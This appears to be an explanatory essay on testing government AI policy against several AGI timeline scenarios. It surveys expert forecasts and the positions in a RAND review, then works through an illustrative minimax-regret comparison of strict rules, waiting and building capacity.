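# Testing AI policy against several scenarios: preparing for many futures or adapting as evidence arrives

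## Why one forecast date is a poor basis for AI policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, yet governments are already choosing policies whose value depends on the answer, including safety rules for AI companies, public laboratories to test new systems, and support for workers who may lose their jobs. Some forecasters give roughly even odds that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, while the median forecast for AGI on one large panel of experts is 2050. Governments setting budgets this year have to decide before these forecasters agree.

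A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a similar level of capability, will arrive. A scenario is a coherent account of how AI might develop, which planners use to test a plan rather than to predict the future. A measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and its taking effect. Its decision window is the time a government has left to choose it and still have it working before it is needed. Suppose a public testing laboratory takes five years to build and staff. The decision window stays open until 2040 if AGI arrives in 2045, but it closed in 2025 if AGI arrives in 2030.

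Planners call a situation like this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. More data does not always help. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI timelines, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it. The review recommends that governments ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

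### The current forecasts

The shortest well-known timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo. Its members mostly forecast milestones on the way to AGI, such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full ranges for all three forecasters, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

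On 10 November the group brought its dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, the closest of their milestones to AGI, arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

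A report of 5 November from METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, influenced them most. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that progress there is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models now help with the work. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite view, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of real research work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But he has little data on Anthropic, which has not released it in the same detail, so the two sides are mostly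 looking at different companies.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May, gives much later dates. It sets a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The much-quoted year 2050 is the median date *if* that happens. Someone who held both median answers would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so their median date without the condition would fall between those years.

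AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main result as a 50% chance by 2042 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. However, the researchers answered in December 2024. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The wording of the question matters even more. The same researchers gave 2098 when asked when it would be possible to automate every *occupation*, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

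The method of pooling the answers also affects a survey date like this one. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

| Forecast | Event | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
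| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 (10th to 90th percentile) |
| Halstead, same update | Same | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland, same update | Same | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the site's own criteria | About five years from 2025 | Not given |
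| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (25th to 75th percentile) |
| Same, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | Same | 2047 | Not given |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio, December 2024 answers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | Not given |
| Same | Every occupation automatable | 2098 | Not given |

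Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. An AI that replaces programmers could exist for years before one that meets the institute's bar. In an online poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, 22.3% said AGI is already here, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, though so small a sample proves little. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are the same. A planner can usefully start by asking which event a given measure depends on. Rules against the theft of a dangerous model have to be in force by the time the model exists, while unemployment support has to be ready when employers start using the model, which may be much later.

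### What a median leaves out

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It doesn't show how early or late the event might come. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord works through Kokotajlo's forecast, from earlier in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. So the best-known advocate of short timelines saw at least a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050, the expert panel's central date.

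Single dates are also easy to misread. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives that year, and many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Ord worries that when a named year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

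The shape of a forecast matters to policy because measures have lead times. Take a measure that needs *L* years to work, is worth *V* if it is working when AGI arrives, and is worth nothing otherwise. If *T* is the number of years until AGI, the expected value of the measure is

*V* × P(*T* > *L*).

A median forecast gives only the date by which transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving, not the chance that it arrives by any other date. Ord's median is 2038, but he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. (By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress.) He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, so a book started now keeps about 80% of its value. A second forecaster could have the same median but be sure that nothing will happen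 before 2035. On her forecast the book keeps all its value and an emergency plan for 2029 is a waste of money, while on Ord's that plan might well be worth paying for.

Two governments could share the whole forecast distribution and still choose different policies. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Their decisions also depend on what each can do and how much risk each will accept.

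Median forecasts also change. A few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, and Forethought's essay records that his forecast has moved later since 2023. Over the same period Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a prominent proponent of long timelines, moved his forecast earlier. During 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier again. In August he gave a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029; by November he thought it likely in 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland moved from about 2030 to 2027 in the same three months. The evidence surprised them because in August even the most aggressive version of their model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. A government that had designed a five-year programme around Kokotajlo's median would have had reason to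 redesign it twice.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has kept moving his forecast for human-level AI earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he estimated "five to 10 years" in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 that autumn. He also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously, which gives them a reason not to treat his dates as pure forecasts.

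Most revisions have moved forecasts earlier, and there is some support for favouring the forecasters who predicted the earliest dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been the most over-cautious. Experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The expert panel's own record fits this pattern. Its median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is a fair reason to give the panel's 2050 forecast less weight, but a much weaker reason to adopt 2027, because a forecaster can correctly predict 18 months of benchmark results and still misjudge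 what it takes to replace a profession.

The AI Futures dates assume that nobody slows AI development down, but a government might. Treating such a date as a fixed deadline leaves out the effect of the policy under discussion. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes under a different investment or diplomatic strategy, but few of the published figures are in that form.

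### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord recommends broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, with a probability distribution wide enough to cover the dates that informed people find credible. He argues that too many capable people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, which would mean giving almost no weight to the possibility that the others understand the question better. He adds that most of these people are themselves unsure, even when they give a headline year. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

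Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. He also warns against waiting until the experts agree, because he thinks the uncertainty about timelines will probably last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will still be possible.

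The breadth of the forecast also affects what a plan should contain. Ord split Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AGI by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A plan made only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would offer no protection if AGI arrived earlier and make no use of the extra years if it arrived later. A measure that depends on today's arrangements may also no longer fit if AGI arrives late, because by 2035 the leading companies may have changed, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own, and public opinion on AI may be very different.

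Those percentages predate METR's report, and Kokotajlo would now give the current term a much higher probability. The argument still holds, because even the AI Futures group's estimate of a 35 to 65% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 leaves a 35 to 65% chance that it does not come by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it has no fallback in case things take longer.

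Ord's case is weaker on how wide the distribution should be. He suggests that blending the forecasts of a few leading experts would be reasonable, but if some of them have better records, as Todd's scoring suggests, their forecasts should get more weight. A broad distribution also doesn't determine how a government should divide its money. Ord wants governments to spend more on early scenarios than their probabilities alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them, while still funding slower projects with large payoffs.

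Governments can respond to a range of forecast dates for AGI in broadly three ways. They can plan for short timelines, favouring measures that are useful mainly if AGI arrives within a few years. They can adapt, taking small steps and adjusting policy as evidence comes in. Or they can prepare now for the whole range by building capacities that would be useful in most scenarios.

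## Four expert positions and how they become test scenarios

A planner preparing for several futures needs a short list of them, and forecast dates alone aren't enough to make one. Two experts may both forecast 2040 for different reasons. One expects a scientific breakthrough in the late 2030s, while the other expects AGI by 2030 and then ten years of companies learning to use it. A government that prepared only for the late breakthrough would have no security rules ready in 2030.

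Sarma and colleagues deal with this by sorting experts according to how they think AI progress works. Each expert position is a typical combination of beliefs that implies a timeline. The RAND review describes three: scaling maximalists, paradigm shift advocates and economic sceptics. Paradigm shift advocates differ so much among themselves that the review splits them into a group with nearer timelines and a more sceptical group, which makes four positions.

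### The three disagreements behind the positions

The positions come from different answers to three questions, which the review calls cruxes. They concern capability, diffusion and takeoff.

The capability crux is whether companies can reach AGI by building larger versions of today's AI. Today's models learn patterns from data, and they have improved predictably as their makers added data and computing power. These regularities, called scaling laws, have held over several orders of magnitude. The gains could still shrink, for instance if companies run out of text to train on. One estimate has them using up the stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Or the gains could continue without producing general intelligence, because the models remain unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores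 would do little to resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, if researchers test the resulting models on long, unfamiliar problems.

The diffusion crux is how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Studies of AI at work have found both slowdowns and speedups. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company in which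 coding assistants raised the rate of completed tasks by 26%, and a separate trial in which they improved completion times by 30%. Newer tools have since overtaken the ones used in all of these trials. The METR result is better evidence that people misjudge their own speed than that AI will spread slowly.

The takeoff crux is how fast AI improves after it reaches roughly human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by elapsed time, with a fast one lasting minutes to days and a slow one lasting decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, which would still be far faster than any growth on record. The two measures can diverge if an AI company's internal systems improve quickly while its products lag behind.

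The takeoff question has three main answers. People who expect a rapid takeoff think that AI will do much of AI research, that better AI will then do still more of it, and that years of progress could fit into months or weeks. People who expect a gradual takeoff reply that AI would have to speed up research slightly, then modestly, before it could do so dramatically, and that outsiders would notice each stage. People who expect a persistent bottleneck think that hardware, data or a shortage of good ideas would still limit the pace, so a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

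### What each group believes

Scaling maximalists think today's methods, with modest improvements, are enough to reach AGI. They expect AI to speed up its own development, companies to adopt it quickly, and AGI to arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. *AI 2027* is the most detailed public account of this position, and its authors became more confident during 2026. AI Futures reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder after seeing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He had required an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year. The policy that follows from this position is urgent spending on safety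 and preparation for rapid social change.

Paradigm shift advocates with nearer timelines think deep learning is a sound foundation but that AGI needs some further invention. Most of them expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, with a gradual takeoff. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no internal model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. He has proposed a design that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next piece of text. A government that accepts this view would build capacity steadily and watch for the missing invention.

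The more sceptical experts expect deep learning to reach fundamental limits, which puts AGI in the 2050s or later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, is one of them. Some add that current systems could not invent their own replacement, because they cannot reliably make the conceptual leap this would take. If they are right, automated research would not bring AGI sooner. AEI (2025) described an earlier RAND report, *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*, as one of many small reasons to temper expectations. The policy that matches this position is to govern the narrow AI that exists, avoid preparing too much for AGI, and fund a variety of research approaches.

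Economic sceptics doubt that the economy will change quickly, whatever AI can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Regulators have to approve new uses, firms have to reorganise around them, and somebody has to build the robots and factories for physical work. Workers and voters may also resist. Economic sceptics expect the transformation in the 2040s or later and favour labour policy that responds to effects as they appear.

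### Why economic scepticism is a separate dimension

It is tempting to line the four positions up from early to late, but the dates refer to different events. The maximalists and the paradigm shift advocates are dating AGI itself, while the economic sceptics are dating its effect on the economy. Let *C* be the year in which AGI first exists and *D* the number of years it takes to spread. The economy is then transformed in the year

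*E* = *C* + *D*.

Maximalists and paradigm shift advocates disagree mainly about *C*, and economic sceptics disagree with the maximalists about *D*. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right if *D* is 15 years. A third person who expects AGI in 2043 and very fast adoption, with a *D* of 2 years, would also predict major job effects in 2045. A ministry planning retraining could treat her forecast and the economist's alike, but a security agency could not, because an AGI model worth stealing would exist in 2030 if the computer scientist is right and only in 2043 if she is.

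The two quantities influence each other. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own adoption, which would shorten *D*. Slow adoption could also delay *C*. Hobbs and colleagues point out that investment in AI depends on returns, so a long wait for productivity gains could reduce funding for the next generation of models. A planner can vary *C* and *D* separately but should be wary of pairing an extremely capable AI with an adoption rate taken from the age of electrification.

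### From positions to scenarios

To become a usable scenario, a position needs dates, a description of what people outside the AI companies can see, and a first point of failure. The dates in the table below come from Sarma and colleagues. The other two columns follow from the mechanisms and are more speculative.

| Scenario | Dates | What outsiders see | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling works and AI speeds up research | AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s | Heavy spending on data centres; products that lag behind the companies' internal systems | Oversight that works in yearly cycles |
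| A further invention is needed | AGI between the mid-2030s and 2040s | Steady gains with persistent weak spots, then a new method that overtakes the old one | Rules written around today's methods |
| Deep learning reaches its limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Better scores on familiar tests, little progress on unfamiliar problems | Support for bodies set up to deal with AGI alone |
| AI is capable but spreads slowly | AGI possibly by 2030; economic change in the 2040s or later | Impressive demonstrations, uneven use at work, flat national statistics | Security measures that wait for economic evidence |

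In the maximalist scenario, yearly oversight fails because too much happens between reviews. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments use, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of that year because capabilities had moved faster than its annual cycle. Progress will also be harder for outsiders to follow if most of the gains come from AI systems doing research, because much of the evidence will be in the companies' internal records. Outsiders can track gains driven by more computing power through chip orders and power stations.

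The further-invention scenario causes the most trouble for rules that identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. Regulators find this measure attractive because it is easy to define and comparatively easy to observe. But it is already a crude guide to capability, and a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model well below the threshold. The new method might also come from a company the existing rules do not cover.

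If deep learning reaches its limits before AGI arrives, a government may find it hard to justify the agencies it created for AGI. Closing them could still be a mistake because, as Sarma and colleagues note, systems well short of AGI could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion. An agency whose staff can test for those dangers would still have work to do in 2040, but one whose only task was to prepare for superintelligence might not.

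The slow-diffusion scenario shows the problem with using one signal for every purpose. Governments can use employment figures to guide labour policy as long as disruption takes years to unfold. But those figures would come too late for biosecurity, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before any firm has bought it.

### Scenario sets that start from capability

Other groups start with how capable AI becomes and leave the cause open. Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score each path on nine human abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and the scores stay there if progress stalls. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven of the abilities and 4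 on the two that involve handling objects and acting in the physical world. They treat AGI with full physical skills, and superintelligence beyond it, as variants of the accelerating path.

Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of the tasks that AI will be able to complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would need.

| Path | Software tasks | Tasks using a computer's screen and programs | Assumption | Historical comparison |
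|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Task length doubles once more and stops | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | 2 days | 3 hours | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | 24 days | More than a month | Doubling keeps its current pace | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Accelerates | More than a month | More than a month | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

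Numbers like these are easier to check than a phrase such as "rapid progress", but they depend heavily on the assumed doubling rate. For computer use, the figure starts at about a minute and a half and grows to more than a month by 2030 if doubling continues, but to only three hours at the slower rate. Some of the figures are also already out of date. The paper uses information up to October 2025, and in December METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks of nearly five hours half the time, as Sarma and colleagues record. On that measure, AI had passed the stalled path's figure for 2030 before the paper came out in February 2026. AI Futures then found that newer models had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. A stall is still possible, but a planner testing for one should start it from the current level of capability.

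The OECD paths and the RAND positions cover different questions, and a planner can use both. Each OECD path has several possible causes. Progress could stall, for example, because scaling stops working, investors leave, the public turns against AI, or a government halts development. The cause may hardly matter in a test of unemployment insurance, but it matters a great deal in a test of a research budget. Public money for new methods might end a stall caused by technical limits, but it would do little about one caused by public opposition.

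No OECD path corresponds to economic scepticism, because adoption can be fast or slow on any of the four. Hobbs and colleagues write that firms go on adopting existing AI after progress stalls, and that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow public uptake. The two ends of the paradigm shift position are also hard to tell apart on a chart that stops in 2030, since neither expects AGI by then. A government testing a measure with a long lead time would have to extend the paths by a decade or two.

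The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) shows one way to add the missing dimension. Its four scenarios for 2030 combine AI progress with workforce readiness, so the same technology can arrive in a prepared or an unprepared labour market. A planner could replace workforce readiness with the speed of diffusion to get a simple grid of *C* against *D*.

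*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, covers a wider range. Its five scenarios run from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment stall, to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them partly to provoke thought, and follows their effects on geopolitics, security and the social contract as well as on growth. Its method draws on scenario work outside AI. CFG took the idea of testing AI trajectories against outside shocks from an earlier RAND project, and an interest in how supply bottlenecks and scarce resources can speed up or hold back a technology from the energy company Shell. None of the four RAND positions includes such a shock, but a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would delay the maximalists' AGI even if they were right about scaling.

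The British government has also updated its scenarios. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), working with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry, says it wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline. A shared set has a practical advantage over a cleverer one that only one ministry uses, because the treasury and the interior ministry can check whether their plans assume the same future. GO-Science also warns that the real future may combine elements of all its scenarios.

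### Where the typology falls short

The largest omission from the RAND typology is a long stagnation. Sarma and colleagues assume that investment and improvement will broadly continue. They acknowledge that a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause another AI winter, but say they do not develop that case. The sceptical paradigm shift position does not cover it either, because that position concerns the date of AGI and is compatible with decades of useful progress in narrower systems. In a long stagnation, questions about AGI would become less pressing, and a government would worry more about its wider research base and its competitiveness. The OECD's stalled path and CFG's AI winter are better starting points for testing policy against stagnation.

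The typology also covers only four of the 18 possible combinations of beliefs, which come from three answers on capability (scaling is enough, a further invention is needed, or the whole approach has to change), two on diffusion and three on takeoff. Many of the other 14 are implausible or would lead to the same policies. But none of the four positions includes the persistent bottleneck view, which would make a distinct and fairly comfortable scenario. AGI would arrive early and superintelligence would not follow for another decade, so a government would have time to learn from AGI in use before facing anything stronger.

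People often fit the categories badly. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, combines the maximalists' view of capability with something close to the economic sceptics' view of adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he expects diffusion to be slow enough that superhuman AI will usually arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. He reasons that AI has gone from below a child's level to expert level in many fields within a few years, and that the remaining distance to the top human performers is smaller. This may be the hardest case for governments, which would see little sign in the economy of what was happening in the laboratories. LeCun's timeline also fits his category poorly. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. Taken at face value, his central guess falls in the early 2030s,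 ahead of the dates that go with his position. Sarma and colleagues accept that the categories are ideal types and that people move between them.

Their evidence about who believes what also varies in age. Amodei's latest statement in the review dates from January 2026, LeCun's from 2024, and the essay that represents Marcus from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers based the classification on published work and did not survey experts to find out whether their beliefs cluster this way. They also had to correct some citations invented by the language models that drafted the review. They saw no sign that these errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they could not rule out blind spots that all the models share. Language models easily produce tidy sets of categories, which is a reason to use this one to suggest scenarios but to be more cautious about accepting it as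 a finding about experts.

Some critics would reject all four positions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes the whole subject as "deep hype", a form of overpromising about a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check the claims now. It argues that uncertainty about AGI helps its promoters by keeping investors interested and making regulation look obsolete. Its evidence comes from statements and documents by the leaders of the AGI effort, which can show how they promote the idea but not what their systems will be able to do. Some of their nearer-term claims have also proved checkable, as METR's measurements show. Still, Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that the firms investing the most often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending does not independently confirm the forecast dates. A planner could turn the critique into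 a scenario in which investors stop believing the promise and withdraw their money before the technology matures.

The typology also doesn't estimate how many experts hold each position or how likely each is to be right, and readers can easily mistake four rows in a table for four equal chances. Splitting the paradigm shift advocates in two gives them half the table, and splitting the maximalists by how fast they expect takeoff to be would have given them a larger share. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities too. The experts they consulted mostly expected the capabilities of 2030 to match the slowing or continuing path, but all of them thought a wide range plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. A planner can look for failures in each scenario without knowing the odds, but will need at least rough odds to decide which failures are worth the effort of preventing.

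## How to test a policy against several scenarios

Governments often try to agree on the odds of each possible future and then choose the policy with the best expected result. This approach causes problems when experts disagree as widely as they do about AGI. Opponents can attack the forecast behind a policy without discussing the policy itself, and supporters can become too sure of a single date for AGI. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Robert Lempert of RAND argues that under these conditions, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

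In a stress test, the planner starts with the policies, works out how each one performs in several scenarios, and only then asks how likely a scenario would have to be to change the choice. The steps are to state the goal, list the policies, score each policy and compute its regret in each scenario, find out what makes it fail, repair it, and test the repaired version.

### A worked example

The losses in this example are invented. Suppose a government wants to limit the harm from advanced AI and also counts any harm caused by its own policies. It measures losses on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst outcome in the test. The score for a rule that prevents accidents but delays useful medicines therefore reflects both effects.

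The government compares three policies: imposing strict rules now, such as licences for training large models; waiting until serious effects appear; and building capacity, for example by hiring specialists and setting up a testing laboratory. It includes waiting because that is what happens if nobody decides anything.

The four scenarios roughly follow the expert positions: AGI arrives by 2030, in the late 2030s, or after 2050, or AI becomes very capable soon but spreads slowly. None of them should already include the policy under test. If a department added its own rules to a scenario that already had strong regulation, it would count some of the benefit twice. GO-Science built its five AI scenarios from six critical uncertainties and left out any intervention by the British government so that departments could use them to test and develop policies.

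The table gives the loss for each policy in each scenario, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AGI by 2030 | AGI in the late 2030s | AGI after 2050 | Fast capability, slow diffusion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 30 (0) | 25 (10) | 40 (35) | 30 (15) | 35 |
| Waiting | 100 (70) | 35 (20) | 5 (0) | 40 (25) | 70 |
| Building capacity | 45 (15) | 15 (0) | 12 (7) | 15 (0) | 15 |

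Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy for that scenario:

*regret* = *loss of this policy* − *smallest loss of any listed policy in the same scenario*.

If AGI arrives by 2030, strict rules have the smallest loss, 30. Building capacity loses 45, so its regret is 45 − 30 = 15, and the regret of waiting is 100 − 30 = 70. If AGI arrives after 2050, waiting has the smallest loss, 5, so the regret of strict rules is 40 − 5 = 35. Regret leaves out harm that none of the three policies could have prevented. All three lose at least 30 points in the 2030 scenario, so those 30 points are no reason to choose one over another.

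The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is building capacity, whose largest regret is 15, compared with 35 and 70 for the other two. Strict rules do better if AGI comes by 2030, and waiting does better if AGI comes after 2050, but building capacity is never much worse than the best policy.

### How exact the odds need to be

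Minimax regret uses no probabilities, which is useful when people can't agree on any. But it gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one, even though most people have some idea of the odds. A planner can instead work out the range of odds over which each policy does best.

Take only the scenarios in which AGI arrives by 2030 or after 2050, and let *q* be the chance of the early one. The expected losses are:

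- strict rules: 30*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 − 10*q*
- waiting: 100*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 95*q*
- building capacity: 45*q* + 12(1 − *q*) = 12 + 33*q*

Capacity has a lower expected loss than waiting when 12 + 33*q* < 5 + 95*q*, which is true when *q* is above 7/62, or about 11%. It has a lower expected loss than strict rules when 12 + 33*q* < 40 − 10*q*, which is true when *q* is below 28/43, or about 65%. Capacity therefore has the lowest expected loss of the three when *q* is between about 11% and 65%.

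| Chance of AGI by 2030 | Strict rules | Waiting | Building capacity | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.5 | 9.8 | 13.7 | Waiting |
| 20% | 38.0 | 24.0 | 18.6 | Capacity |
| 60% | 34.0 | 62.0 | 31.8 | Capacity |
| 80% | 32.0 | 81.0 | 38.4 | Strict rules |

An official who puts the chance at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 60% don't have to settle their disagreement before acting, because given these losses both should build capacity. They only have to agree that the chance is between 11% and 65%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure. The range also shows which disagreements matter. New evidence should change an official's vote if it moves her estimate from 15% to 5%, but not if it moves it from 30% to 50%.

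People outside the range may still accept the compromise if they expect it to be only slightly worse than the policy they prefer. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to lose 33 points with strict rules and 35.1 with the capacity compromise, a difference of about 2 points.

Calculating expected losses across all four scenarios takes more than one probability, and the planner has to define the scenarios so that they don't overlap, which means "AGI by 2030" has to refer to early AGI that also spreads quickly. Waiting does 7 points better than capacity if AGI comes after 2050 and at least 20 points worse in each of the other scenarios. Waiting can therefore have the lowest expected loss only if the planner puts more than 20/27, or about 74%, on AGI after 2050. By the same reasoning, strict rules can have the lowest expected loss only if the planner puts more than 40% on early AGI.

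Real forecasts fall on both sides of these limits, so a stress test can narrow a disagreement without ending it. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply about a 60% chance that AGI comes after 2050 or never. Given these scores, that chance is too low to justify waiting. The AI Futures forecasters expect AGI so much earlier that they might well prefer strict rules.

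### Finding the failure and repairing it

Capacity does worst if AGI arrives by 2030, and the next step is to find out why. Suppose the testing laboratory can identify a dangerous model by then, but no law lets anyone stop the company from using it. The plan assumed that parliament would have several years to pass such a law after the laboratory opened. Military planners call this a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would make the plan fail. At the end of the Cold War, RAND developed a method for the US Army in which planners largely list these assumptions and ask which could fail during the life of the plan. They then look for actions that would make the failure less likely or limit the damage, and for signs that it has begun.

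One fix would be to pass the law now but leave it dormant until the government activates it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these standby rules cut the loss in the 2030 scenario from 45 to 34 and raise it by 2 points in each of the others. The losses are then 34, 17, 14 and 17, and the regrets are 4, 2, 9 and 2. The largest regret is 9, compared with 15 for capacity alone. In the two-scenario comparison, the new policy has the lowest expected loss when the chance of AGI by 2030 is between about 15% and 87%.

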